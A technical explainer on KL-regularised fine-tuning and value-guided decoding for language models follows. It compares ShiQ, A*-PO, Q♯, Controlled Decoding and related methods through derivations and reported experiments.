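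Replacing the rewards with ¼ for the preferred response and −¼ for the other gives CoPG the same gradient as identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss. The variance loss of Tang and colleagues, described earlier, extends this idea from pairs of responses to larger groups.

### Estimating the value from the reference model

Because $V^*$ depends only on the rewards and the reference policy, one can also estimate it before training by sampling responses from the reference model and scoring them. A*-PO (Brantley and colleagues, 2025) replaces $V_\phi(x)$ in the DRO loss with this estimate, and then needs only one response per prompt at each update. The estimate is poor for prompts that the reference model almost never solves, as in the earlier example with one success in a thousand attempts.

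Quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), by Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), changes the reward so that $Z$ is known exactly. It replaces each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. If rewards are continuous, the quantiles of the reference model's own responses are uniform between 0 and 1 for every prompt. Hence

$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)$$

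With $\beta=1$, the value of every prompt is $\log1.718=0.541$. Finding the quantile of each response still requires reference samples. The model learns to improve the rank of its responses rather than their raw reward. The formula fails if many responses tie, as they do when a checker gives only 0 or 1.

| Method | Source of $V(x)$ | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| DRO | Separate value network | A second network to train |
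| CoPG | Cancels between two responses | Two scored responses per prompt |
| A*-PO | Average over reference samples | Sampling before training |
| QRPO | Known formula | Sampling to find quantiles |
| ShiQ | The model's own logits | Logits of both models at every token |

### ShiQ

Clavier and colleagues obtain the value from numbers that a language model already computes. Their method, ShiQ (short for "shifted Q"), also applies the Bellman equations at every token. They derive it from plain soft Q-learning by fixing one practical problem at a time.

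The plain version uses the network's output for each token, $q$, as its Q-value, and minimises

$$\mathbb E\sum_t\Big(r_t+\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s_{t+1})\,e^{q(s_{t+1},a)/\beta}-q(s_t,y_t)\Big)^2$$

with the middle term set to zero after the last token. With full coverage, the minimum gives the optimal policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{q/\beta}$ after normalisation. But anyone who used the finished model would have to run the reference model alongside it and combine the two outputs at every token.

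The first repair makes the network's outputs ordinary logits, $h=q/\beta+\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so that a softmax gives the policy directly. This is the convention that moves the reference policy into the reward. Let $u(s)=\log\sum_a e^{h(s,a)}$ be the logarithm of the softmax's normalising sum. The Bellman equation becomes

$$\beta\,h(s_t,y_t)=r_t+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)+\beta\,u(s_{t+1})$$

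The next problem is the model's initial logits. If every reward is zero, the reference policy is already optimal, so training should not change it. But a model that starts with the reference logits has an error of $\beta[u_{\text{ref}}(s_{t+1})-u_{\text{ref}}(s_t)]$ at each token before the last, which is usually not zero. Suppose there are two possible tokens, with logits of 3 and 3 at one step and 5 and 5 at the next. The tokens are equally likely at both steps, but the error is $2\beta$. Training would then adjust the constant added to all the logits at a step, which has no effect on the policy. Since the same weights produce all the logits, these adjustments could also disturb the policy.

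Clavier and colleagues remove the error with potential-based reward shaping, using $-\beta u_{\text{ref}}$ as the potential. The equation becomes

$$\beta\big[h(s_t,y_t)-h_{\text{ref}}(s_t,y_t)\big]=r_t+\beta\big[u(s_{t+1})-u_{\text{ref}}(s_{t+1})\big]$$

With zero reward and $h=h_{\text{ref}}$, both sides are zero. The left side is $Q$ in the convention that keeps the reference policy outside the reward, and the last term is $V$. Substituting $q=\beta(h-h_{\text{ref}})$ into the plain loss gives the same equation. These two repairs therefore change only how the network represents $Q$, not the objective.

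The remaining problem is the slow spread of a final reward, which KLQ avoids with λ-returns. With a one-token loss, the first token of a 500-token response gets no useful signal until roughly the 500th update. Path consistency over the rest of the response removes this delay and gives the final loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ShiQ}}=\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T}\Big[r_k-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid s_k)}\Big]-\beta\big[u_\theta(s_t)-u_{\text{ref}}(s_t)\big]\Big)^2$$

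The loss has one term for the path from each token to the end of the response, so the final reward affects every token in the first update. All the log-ratios and values are zero at that point, so with a single final reward, the error in every term is the reward itself. The log-ratio of the $k$-th token appears in $k$ of the terms, so late tokens initially get more weight than early ones.

ShiQ trains one network and keeps a frozen copy of the reference model. Earlier methods used additional networks. According to Clavier and colleagues, Guo and colleagues (2022) applied PCL to logits with an extra, slowly updated network and no reference policy. B-coder, a method for writing programs, pretrained a separate value network to address the poor starting point. KLQ, ShiQ's closest on-policy counterpart, also builds $Q$ from the log-ratio, but learns $V$ through an additional output.

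### The support condition

The minimum of the ShiQ loss is guaranteed to give the optimal policy, provided that the data has the same support as the reference policy. Every response that the reference policy can give must have a positive probability of appearing in the data, and no other response may appear, but the probabilities need not match those of the reference policy.

No real dataset meets this condition, because a softmax gives every string of tokens a positive probability. In the two-token example, suppose the data contain only the response aa, with its reward of 2. Raising both logits by 2 at the prompt, and again after the token a, brings every error to zero without changing the policy. The guarantee therefore means that the loss has the right target given unlimited data. With a finite dataset, the result depends on how the network generalises, as it does for DPO.

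### How ShiQ performed

The simplest test used the same three-armed bandit as CoPG, with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1, a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.5$. The best arm was the first arm in 10% of the pairs and the second in 5%. ShiQ and CoPG converged to the optimal policy, ShiQ slightly faster, while DPO converged to a biased one. The bias came from the simulated preferences, not from learning offline. The better arm in each pair always won, so the DPO loss kept falling as the gap between the arms grew, whereas the optimal policy picks the best arm only 71% of the time. If the winners had followed the Bradley–Terry model, DPO would have had the correct optimum. Flet-Berliac and colleagues used Bradley–Terry preferences in their version of the test, where IPO was the biased method.

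The second test used a 5×5 grid, with paths from the optimal policy and a random one as data. When the only reward was 7 in the final corner, ShiQ, DPO and CoPG all learned to reach it. Clavier and colleagues then split the reward into 4 at a square along the way and 3 at the corner, and only ShiQ consistently collected both. They explain that DPO and CoPG relied on the terminal reward alone. If so, ShiQ did better because it had more information rather than because it used a token-level loss. A whole-path method given the sum of the rewards has nearly the same optimum here.

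For the language-model tests, Clavier and colleagues trained Cohere's 7-billion-parameter Command R7B on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues and on UltraFeedback. A separate reward model scored the answers to 128 validation prompts. On both datasets, ShiQ roughly matched CoPG in reward and KL divergence without using the pairing of responses. DPO reached a narrower range of rewards on the dialogues. On UltraFeedback it reached similar rewards but moved much further from the reference model. The baseline labelled DRO also did worse on the dialogues, but it was a variant without a value network, so the result does not test DRO as Richemond and colleagues designed it.

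Removing the repairs one at a time showed which of them mattered on the dialogue data:

- **Without the shift for the starting point,** the loss began higher and the final results were worse.
- **Without the multi-step form,** the reward did not spread back through the response properly.
- **With only the $t=1$ term,** which makes the loss apply to whole responses, the results were as good as with the full loss.

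ShiQ did best on BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model calls software functions over several conversation turns and can earn a reward at each one, where it earned higher rewards than multi-turn versions of DPO and CoPG. The test set had only 40 tasks, so a success rate near one half would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The version without a term for every token again did as well as the full loss. Clavier and colleagues say they would expect this when rewards come at each turn, because that version can use them too. The experiment supports using rewards from each turn, but gives no evidence that a loss at every token helps.

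### What the token-level terms add

Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, offer a way to understand these results. In their method (SPO), the value of a partial response is the value of the prompt plus $\beta$ times the log-ratios so far:

$$V_\theta(s_{t+1})=\hat V(x)+\beta\sum_{k=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid s_k)}$$

If only the last token earns a reward, this definition satisfies the soft Bellman equation at every earlier token, whatever the network's weights, because the average of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over next tokens drawn from the reference policy is always 1. Path consistency between any two points also holds automatically. The only possible error is at the end, where the formula must equal the reward. Squaring that error gives the A*-PO loss.

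For a single final reward, therefore, one equation per complete response contains all the information the rewards provide about the optimal policy. ShiQ's additional terms require only that the values it takes from the logits agree with this running sum. They can affect how training proceeds but not its target, which fits the finding that the whole-response version performs equally well.

Measuring the chance of success partway through a response adds information. Cohen and colleagues searched for pivotal tokens, where this chance changes sharply, by repeatedly halving the response and sampling completions. Training the values at these points towards the measured chances improved the results.

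### Results against PPO and GRPO

Cohen and colleagues compared SPO with PPO on competitive programming problems from the CodeContests and TACO collections. They estimated the value of each prompt from 800 reference samples. SPO beat PPO on pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct, and found more varied solutions. Adding stored responses sped up learning and improved the results. SPO also ran about 85% faster, because the machines that generate responses did not need frequent copies of the latest weights. Generating 800 samples per prompt takes a lot of compute before training, although later runs with the same reference model can reuse them.

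In the newest comparison, Matrenok and colleagues trained OLMo-3 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 billion) on the MATH problem set. They tested both on AIME 2026, a competition more recent than either model. A*-PO closely tracked GRPO's performance while using one new response per prompt, where GRPO needs a group of responses.

They also changed A*-PO's rewards to favour at least one success in $k$ attempts, using the prompt-specific penalties from an earlier section. On the hardest MATH validation problems, this version matched PKPO, which was designed for that goal and needs at least $k$ new responses per prompt. Preparing the reference samples added at most 5% to the training time. However, A*-PO learned from responses by recent copies of the model, so these results show that the regression loss can compete with policy gradients on nearly fresh data. SPO's gains from stored responses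 are more direct evidence that such losses can use old data.

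## Steering a fixed model with a learned value function

The methods in the earlier sections all change the language model's weights. The Boltzmann policy needs only the reference model's probabilities and a Q-function, so a second network, the guide, can estimate the Q-function while the language model stays unchanged. The result depends on which Q-function the guide estimates. Two well-known methods used the reference model's ordinary expected reward, which is not the Q-function of the optimal policy. Q♯ corrected this in 2025, and in its tests the correction reduced KL divergence much more clearly than it raised accuracy.

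### Adding a correction to the logits

At each step, the reference model computes its logits, and the guide supplies a Q-value for each candidate token. The sampler adds $Q/\beta$ to the logits and applies the softmax, which gives the Boltzmann policy for that Q-function. This requires access to the reference model's next-token probabilities but not to its weights. The guide can be much smaller than the reference model, and a developer can change β for each request without retraining.

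### Three earlier methods

Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL) comes from Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*. It learns from stored text with rewards, and adds a multiple of $Q-V$ to the logits of a model fine-tuned on the same text. (Subtracting $V$ has no effect on the probabilities.) The Q-function bootstraps from $V$, and $V$ minimises a lopsided squared error,

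$$\big|\tau-\mathbf 1(u<0)\big|\,u^2,\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

With $\tau=0.5$, $V$ is the average of $Q$ over the tokens in the data. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the highest $Q$ among those tokens.

Snell and colleagues use film reviews to show why the average outcome is not enough. Suppose good reviews tend to start with "The movie was" and bad ones with "The movie wasn't", but the best reviews also start with "The movie wasn't". A method that scores each opening by its average outcome will choose "The movie was" and never produce the best reviews.

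One test of ILQL used a game in which a model asks questions about a hidden picture. The model loses one point for each turn until the dialogue identifies the picture, and two points whenever the answer is yes or no. ILQL scored −5.57, compared with −5.91 for a value function trained on average outcomes, −7.48 for fine-tuning on the best dialogues and −10.85 for fine-tuning on all of them. Training a new policy from the same Q-values scored −5.96 and was much more sensitive to its settings than adding those Q-values to the fixed model's logits.

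*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) returned to a guide that predicts an average, namely the expected reward if the reference model finishes the text. One version of the guide learns by regression on the final rewards of the reference model's own responses, and the other by bootstrapping. The paper proves that the resulting policy is optimal for an objective in which the policy chooses only the next token and the reference model writes the rest. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that this objective is more restrictive than the usual one. Token-level DPO, covered earlier, starts from the same objective.

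They also used the guide to choose among blocks of several tokens, sampling $K$ blocks at a time and keeping the one with the highest value. When the goal was longer responses, choosing among six blocks at a time did as well as choosing the best of 50 complete responses. Steering token by token improved helpfulness and harmlessness only a little. Choosing among blocks improved them much more, though choosing the best of $K$ complete responses was better still.

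*Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) uses the same average but presents the result as the solution to the full KL-constrained problem. The method computes values only for the reference model's $k$ most likely tokens and gives all other tokens the average of those values. With GPT-4 as the judge, its summaries beat PPO's 60% of the time, and its dialogue responses beat DPO's 55% of the time. It matched best-of-128 sampling on both tasks. PPO was unstable on the dialogue task even after more than 20 hyperparameter settings were tried, so only the DPO comparison is informative there.

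Han and colleagues also used a 1-billion-parameter guide to steer GPT-3.5, whose weights were not public. Using the probabilities of the five most likely tokens from OpenAI's interface, they raised GPT-3.5's success rate at operating a home-search tool from 62.8% to 84.5%.

### The wrong average

Zhou and colleagues point out that the full objective requires the soft optimal Q-function. With a single final reward $r$, the two quantities are

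$$Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\,r\mid s,a\,],\qquad Q^*(s,a)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid s,a\big]$$

The first assumes that steering stops after the next token. The second uses the closed form from an earlier section and accounts for steering at every later token too. They agree at the last token because no later tokens remain to steer.

In the two-token example, the optimal policy picks *a* as the first token with probability 0.607. Controlled Decoding, like token-level DPO, picks it only half the time, because it uses the average reward of each token's continuations, which doesn't account for the possibility of reaching the best one more often. ILQL makes the opposite error if $\tau$ is close to 1. It values *a* at 2 and *b* at 1, the best rewards still available after each, and picks *a* with probability 0.731, because these values leave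 out the KL penalty for reaching the best continuation.

Zhou and colleagues use a small tree to show how much the error can matter. The left branch always earns 0.1. On the right branch, the reference model earns 1 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.05. With β = 0.1, the soft Q-value of the right branch is

$$0.1\,\ln\big(0.05\,e^{10}+0.95\big)\approx0.70$$

Suppose the reference model takes each branch half the time. The optimal policy then goes right 99.8% of the time and gets an average reward of 0.997, while Controlled Decoding goes right 38% of the time and gets 0.44. Lowering β to 0.01 weakens the penalty and should allow a higher reward, but Controlled Decoding then almost always goes left and its average reward falls to 0.11.

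The paper also concludes that Controlled Decoding can end up further from the reference model than the optimal policy does, but its calculation omits part of the optimal policy's divergence. As β approaches zero, the paper gives the optimal policy's KL divergence as $\ln(1/p_R)$, where $p_R$ is the reference probability of going right. After going right, the optimal policy must also choose the 5% continuation, which adds $\ln20\approx3.0$. Controlled Decoding therefore has the higher divergence only if the reference model goes left less than one twentieth as often as it goes right.

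### What changes when rewards are 0 or 1

If a checker marks each answer right or wrong, the only unknown is $p(s,a)$, the chance that the reference model succeeds after adding token $a$. Both methods can use the same estimate of $p$, and differ only in how they convert it into a weight:

$$\text{Q♯: }\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\big[1+p\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)\big]\qquad\quad\text{Controlled Decoding: }\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{p/\beta}$$

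The table shows how strongly each formula favours the better of two tokens when β = 0.1.

| Chances of success | Q♯ | Controlled Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 1.8 times | 55 times |
| 0.01 and 0.001 | 9.6 times | 1.1 times |

For small β, the Q♯ weight is almost proportional to $p$, so the policy is approximately the reference model conditioned on eventual success. Its KL divergence for a prompt is at most $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ here means the success rate for the whole prompt. For a problem that the reference model solves half the time, this limit is 0.69. Controlled Decoding is instead very sensitive to differences between promising tokens and hardly sensitive to differences between poor ones. As β shrinks, it approaches always choosing the token with the highest probability of success, even if the alternatives are nearly as good.

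### How Q♯ trains its guide

Q♯ learns the distribution of final rewards when the reference model finishes a text. For right-or-wrong answers, this means estimating $p$. Each round has four steps:

1. Choose a random point in the response and let the guided model write up to it.
2. Let the unguided reference model write the rest, and record the reward $r$.
3. Store every partial text after the switch, together with that reward.
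4. Train the guide on all the data so far with the cross-entropy loss, $-r\log\hat p-(1-r)\log(1-\hat p)$.

For other rewards, the guide divides the reward range into bins and predicts a probability for each. The learned distribution does not depend on the penalty strength β, so one guide works for any β.

Q♯ trains its value function on texts that the guided model begins and the reference model finishes. Because the reference model always finishes the text, the training target stays fixed and Q♯ needs no bootstrapping, whereas PPO's value network must track a changing policy. The guided model writes the beginning because the value function has to be accurate on the texts it will score in use, and these differ more from the reference model's own texts as the steering takes effect.

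Zhou and colleagues prove that a slightly modified version, which picks a random token at the switch, approaches the optimal policy. For right-or-wrong rewards, the total shortfall over $K$ rounds satisfies

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^*-V^{\pi_k}\big)\;\lesssim\;A\left(\sqrt{b\sum_{k,t}\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1-p}{p}\Big]}+b\,\max\frac1p\right)$$

where $A$ is the size of the vocabulary, $V^{\pi_k}$ is the soft value of the policy in round $k$, and $b$ measures how hard the guide's prediction task is. If $b$ stays bounded, the average shortfall per round shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt K$.

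The proof assumes deterministic transitions, a guide that can represent the true reward distribution exactly, and a training procedure whose predictions are, over time, nearly as good as the best available. It does not require the stronger assumption, common in Q-learning theory, that the guide can also represent the result of every Bellman update.

The bound is numerically weak for language models. It grows in proportion to the vocabulary size, which is perhaps 100,000 tokens. It also depends on the smallest $p$ among texts that the reference model might write, and a fatal error can bring $p$ to zero. The general form of the bound remains finite then, but it replaces $1/p$ with $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 for β = 0.1.

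### Star graphs

Zhou and colleagues first tested Q♯ on a puzzle from Bachmann and Nagarajan that uses star graphs, in which several paths lead out from a centre. The model receives a shuffled list of the graph's connections and must write the path from the centre to a given end point. Only the first step is difficult, since every later node follows from the one before. Ordinary next-token training teaches the model a shortcut, picking a first node at random and following its path to the end. With $d$ paths, this succeeds $1/d$ of the time on new graphs.

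*PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) repeats the comparison on the same data and adds the PITA method, described below. RPO is a variant of DPO that also raises the likelihood of the chosen response. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Method | 2 paths of length 5 | 5 paths of length 5 | 3 paths of length 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 49.9 | 19.8 | 33.2 |
| REINFORCE | 49.2 | 13.1 | 26.0 |
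| DPO | 37.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RPO | 49.7 | 19.9 | 33.5 |
| Q♯ | 99.9 | 97.0 | 98.6 |
| Controlled Decoding | 99.9 | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| PITA | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.9 |

The soft Q-function cannot explain the large gap between the guided and fine-tuned models, because Controlled Decoding, which uses an ordinary average instead, did at least as well as Q♯. The reference model almost always succeeds after the right first node and never succeeds after a wrong one, so an ordinary average of its results also identifies the right node.

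The experiment does not isolate the difference between values and policies either. The guides are separate networks that learned to classify paths as right or wrong. REINFORCE, DPO and RPO had to change the network that had learned the shortcut, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that such a shortcut is hard to unlearn. A frozen model with a guide is itself a policy, so one could train the guide with the DPO loss, but the published comparison does not include this test. If that also removed the shortcut, the advantage would come from using a separate network, not from learning values.

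The objectives of the policy-based methods do not favour the shortcut. In DPO's training pairs, for instance, the correct path is always the preferred one. But DPO lowered the probability of both paths and performed poorly even on its training graphs, which suggests a problem with optimisation. The learning rate may contribute, since REINFORCE used a rate ten times lower than the other post-training methods.

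### Mathematics problems

The next tests used GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). The guides had 1 billion parameters, and Q♯ used β = 0.1.

| Problems and model | Accuracy: unguided | Accuracy: Controlled Decoding | Accuracy: Q♯ | KL: Controlled Decoding | KL: Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
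| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ was more accurate in all four comparisons, but by small margins. The standard error of each accuracy is about 1 percentage point on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test problems, and about 2 points on the 500 MATH problems. The differences in KL divergence are much larger and fit the two formulas above. When Zhou and colleagues weakened the penalty on GSM8K, Controlled Decoding's divergence rose so sharply that its accuracy fell below that of the unguided model. Q♯ was much less sensitive to β.

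Other training choices affected accuracy about as much as the choice of Q-function. On validation problems from GSM8K and MATH, replacing the cross-entropy loss with squared error lowered Q♯'s accuracy by 0.9 and 2.0 points, respectively. A second round of data collection raised it by 1.2 and 1.1 points.

Even Q♯ remains far from the optimal policy. With β = 0.1 and an exact Q-function, guidance would raise a model's chance of solving a problem from 10% to 99.96%. Q♯'s accuracy of 78.4% therefore implies large errors in the guide's estimates, and better estimates could improve accuracy much more than any further change to the formula.

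A small guide can also help a much larger model. A 1-billion-parameter guide raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter guide raised it to 64.1%. The older Llama 3 70B gained less, rising from 45.6% to 46.4% with the smaller guide and 46.7% with the larger one. These gains are close to the sampling error for 500 problems, although the score rose in all four cases. Zhou and colleagues did not compare Q♯ with fine-tuning on these problems, so the results do not show whether training a guide makes better use of the same data than fine-tuning does.

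### The cost of a guide

A fine-tuned model takes no more computation to run than the original, but a guide adds computation at every token, and the amount depends on its design. One design outputs a Q-value for every token in the vocabulary in a single pass. The other takes the text plus one candidate token as input and returns a single number, so scoring a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 100,000 evaluations per step. The second design was about 1 point more accurate in Zhou and colleagues' tests, so they made it practical by scoring only the 20 most likely tokens. They process all 20 in one pass and prevent the candidates from affecting one another's scores.

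Han and colleagues estimate that if the main model needs $m$ units of computation per token and the guide needs $n$, guided decoding with $k$ candidates takes about $m+kn$. Choosing the best of $N$ complete responses takes about $N(m+n)$. With an 8-billion-parameter model, a 1-billion-parameter guide and 20 candidates, guided decoding takes about 28 units per token, compared with 8 for a fine-tuned model. Processing the candidates together is faster but barely reduces the arithmetic.

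Sampling several unguided answers is a strong alternative to guidance at this level of compute. Eight answers from Llama 3 8B take 64 units per token position, and the most common final answer among them was right on 85.8% of GSM8K problems, compared with 78.4% for a single guided answer. Using the Q♯ guide only to pick the best of eight finished answers gave 85.9%. On MATH, picking answers this way raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.9% to 54.0%, while token-by-token guidance raised it to 46.7%. Guidance can also be combined with voting, and a vote among eight guided answers reached 88.1% on GSM8K. Voting requires final answers that can be compared, so it does not work for essays or proofs.

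A guide that several models can share may reduce the total training needed. In theory, a guide is correct only for the reference model whose continuations it learned from, but Mudgal and colleagues moved theirs to larger models of the same family without retraining, and it still performed about as well as choosing the best of $K$ responses. It also worked on top of a model already trained with DPO, and the two together needed 8 candidate blocks to match what the guide alone achieved with 32.

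### Guidance from preferences

Q♯ needs a reward for every response. PITA needs only comparisons. For each partial text $s$, it fixes one completion as a yardstick, $\bar y_s$, which the reference model writes by always choosing its most likely token. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward of any other completion $y$ is

$$r(y)=r(\bar y_s)+\log\frac{P(y\succ\bar y_s)}{1-P(y\succ\bar y_s)}$$

Substituting this into the formula for $Q^*$ adds the same unknown term, $r(\bar y_s)$, to the Q-value of every next token. The softmax cancels this term, so the guide only needs to learn how often completions beat $\bar y_s$.

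The exact formula averages an exponential over individual completions. PITA's practical version instead predicts the average win rate and converts it into a Q-value, which brings back the problem in the tree. Suppose one token always leads to a completion with a 20% chance of beating the yardstick. After a second token, one completion in twenty has a 90% chance and the rest have a 10% chance. The second token's average win rate is 14%, so PITA ranks the first token higher. With β = 0.1, the exact formula ranks the second higher, giving it a value of 1.90 compared with −1.39 for the first.

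PITA reached 77.1% accuracy on GSM8K with Llama 3 8B, with a KL divergence of 6.15. Its accuracy was close to Q♯'s, but its divergence was more like Controlled Decoding's. Bobbili and colleagues also trained a reward model on the preferences and gave its scores to Q♯. This version of Q♯ reached 67.2%, below the unguided model. With less data and a single round of training, it fell to 49.9%, while PITA reached 74.8%.

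The result supports skipping the reward model when it is hard to train. However, the preferences came largely from checking final answers, since a correct answer automatically beat a wrong one and a language model judged only the ties. The test therefore provides little evidence about noisy human preferences. In a second test, the task was to generate positive film reviews, and a sentiment classifier chose the winner of each pair. PITA raised the average sentiment score from −0.52 to 0.01, while Q♯ reached 0.22 by using the classifier's scores directly.

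### Combining several guides

A learned value function can also adapt a model to one person's tastes. If a user cares about several qualities, the reward can be a weighted sum with one term for each quality. The ordinary average of that sum is the same weighted sum of the separate averages, so value functions learned separately can be combined without retraining. Value Augmented Sampling does this for accuracy, coverage and brevity in summaries.

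Soft Q-functions do not add up in this way. In the two-token example, suppose one reward is 1 only for aa and another is 1 only for ab. Their sum is 1 for every response that starts with a, so the soft value of the summed reward after a is exactly 1. But each reward alone has a soft value of 0.62 after a, and adding these gives 1.24, which is too high because a response cannot be both aa and ab.

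Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Souping*, add soft Q-functions anyway, but learn the weights from the user's feedback. They train 15 to 32 specialist versions of a model with a DPO-style loss, each on a different kind of preference. As in the earlier section on DPO, the difference between a specialist's logits and the reference model's gives the specialist's Q-function, up to a constant at each step. For a new user, they fit only one weight per specialist, using a small logistic regression.

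Their theory assumes that rewards are linear in the reference model's internal features and that only a limited stretch of recent text matters. Under these assumptions, they bound the loss from combining specialists, but the bound stays above zero even if the combined Q-function can match the user's exactly.

Chow and colleagues compared their method with fine-tuning a separate model for each user by reinforcement learning. On average, it achieved 83% of the fine-tuned models' performance on general instructions, 88% on writing prompts for an image generator and 72% on sleep coaching. It also beat a method that averages the specialists' weights. Its performance dropped noticeably with fewer than 7, 5 and 13 specialists on the three tasks, respectively.

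Each task had only five test users, all simulated by reward models or language models, and the steered models had at most 4 billion parameters. The comparison still gives a direct estimate of how much worse steering performs than fine-tuning. But steering doesn't require a new model for each new user, although the exact version of the method has to compute every specialist's logits at each token.

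## Why methods with the same optimum give different models

Given the same reward and penalty, PPO, DPO, KLQ, ShiQ and exact value-guided decoding all have the same optimal policy. The models they produce still differ, and published comparisons reach different conclusions about which method is better. The equivalences in the earlier sections depend on assumptions that real training violates, and each violation hurts some methods more than others. Most of the evidence concerns reward models and fresh data, and much less compares learning values with learning a policy.

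### Three contrasts that are easy to confuse

DPO and PPO are both policy-based on the definition used here, although they are often treated as examples of two opposed families. They differ in the source of the reward and the responses they learn from. PPO uses a separate reward model and learns online, from responses the policy generates during training. DPO fits the policy directly to preferences and learns offline, from stored responses. Other methods combine these features differently.

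| Method | Type | Source of reward | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy-based | Separate reward model | New |
| KLQ | Value-based | Separate reward model | New |
| DPO | Policy-based | Preferences, used directly | Stored |
| Online DPO with new preference labels | Policy-based | Preferences, used directly | New |
| Online DPO with a reward model | Policy-based | Separate reward model | New |
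| CoPG on stored data | Policy-based | Given scores | Stored |
| ShiQ | Value-based | Given scores | Stored |

PPO and KLQ differ only in whether they are policy-based or value-based, and they reached similar rewards. The same is the only difference between ShiQ and CoPG here, and they performed about equally on dialogue. Guided and fine-tuned models performed very differently on the star-graph tests, but the guides were also separate networks, so the gap can't be attributed to that distinction alone. The comparisons that come closest to isolating the effect of using a value-based rather than a policy-based method therefore show little difference.

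### What the equivalences assume

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why it is worth training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning (two-stage training) when DPO uses the same preferences directly. The reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than its training data, and sampling from the policy adds none.

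Fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning provably gives the same policy as DPO if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards. Suppose the best-fitting reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of some policy $\pi$. The optimal policy for that reward is $\pi$, so reinforcement learning returns the same policy as DPO. This holds for any amount of data. With a reference policy, the proof also requires that the network can represent the best-fitting policy.

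The theorem guarantees that the two methods agree, but they could agree on a bad policy. Reaching the true optimum by the same updates requires more:

- **Exact optimisation.** Training finds the minimum of each loss.
- **Sufficient networks.** The policy network can represent the optimal policy, and the reward model can represent the true reward.
- **Coverage.** The data include every relevant response.
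- **Bradley–Terry preferences.** A single reward explains all the choices, and no choice is certain.
- **The same sampling distribution.** The methods learn from the same responses. An earlier section showed that equal gradients require samples from the current policy. The distribution also affects the final result if a network cannot fit all the data, because it determines which errors count most.

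Almost no real run reaches the exact optimum, and DPO's poor results on the star graphs were probably an extreme case of this. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* analyses a milder case, online DPO with new preference labels. When pairs are sampled suitably, the gradient of online DPO is approximately proportional to that of the KL-penalised objective. The approximation gets worse when rewards cover a wide range or the model fits them badly. In tests on a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, with rewards multiplied by 0.4, 1 and 4, two-stage training began to outperform online DPO as the multiplier increased.

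### When preferences are certain

If labellers prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p$, the optimal policy shared by DPO and two-stage training satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

As $p$ approaches 1, the right-hand side goes to infinity for every $\beta$. Azar and colleagues, who introduced IPO in 2023, used this to argue that near-certain preferences make DPO's KL penalty ineffective. The best-fitting policy never gives the losing response, however strong the penalty is.

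The problem is common because most datasets contain only one judgement per pair. The observed win rate is then always 100%, even if people would split 60 to 40. The DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows. Only limited training, or conflicting evidence from other prompts, stops the gap from growing. In ShiQ's three-armed bandit test, where the better arm always won, the growing gap drove DPO past the optimum.

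A separate reward model is trained with the same loss, so in principle it has the same problem. Azar and colleagues argue that the problem matters less in two-stage training because reward models usually underfit their data. The rewards then stay finite, and the KL penalty can limit how far the policy moves. IPO instead sets a finite target for the difference between the log-ratios, which is $1/(2\beta)$ for a response that always wins. With $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the reference policy's odds in favour of that response by $e^5$, or about 148, and then stops.

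### Preference collapse

Even with a perfect reward model, the same formula can give a policy that doesn't match the split in people's preferences. Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion, 60% of people prefer tea to coffee, and the reference policy suggests coffee 95% of the time. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy suggests tea only 7% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$ it suggests tea 75% of the time, and with $\beta=0.05$ more than 99%. The policy reproduces such splits in general only if $\beta=1$ and the reference policy is equally likely to give either answer.

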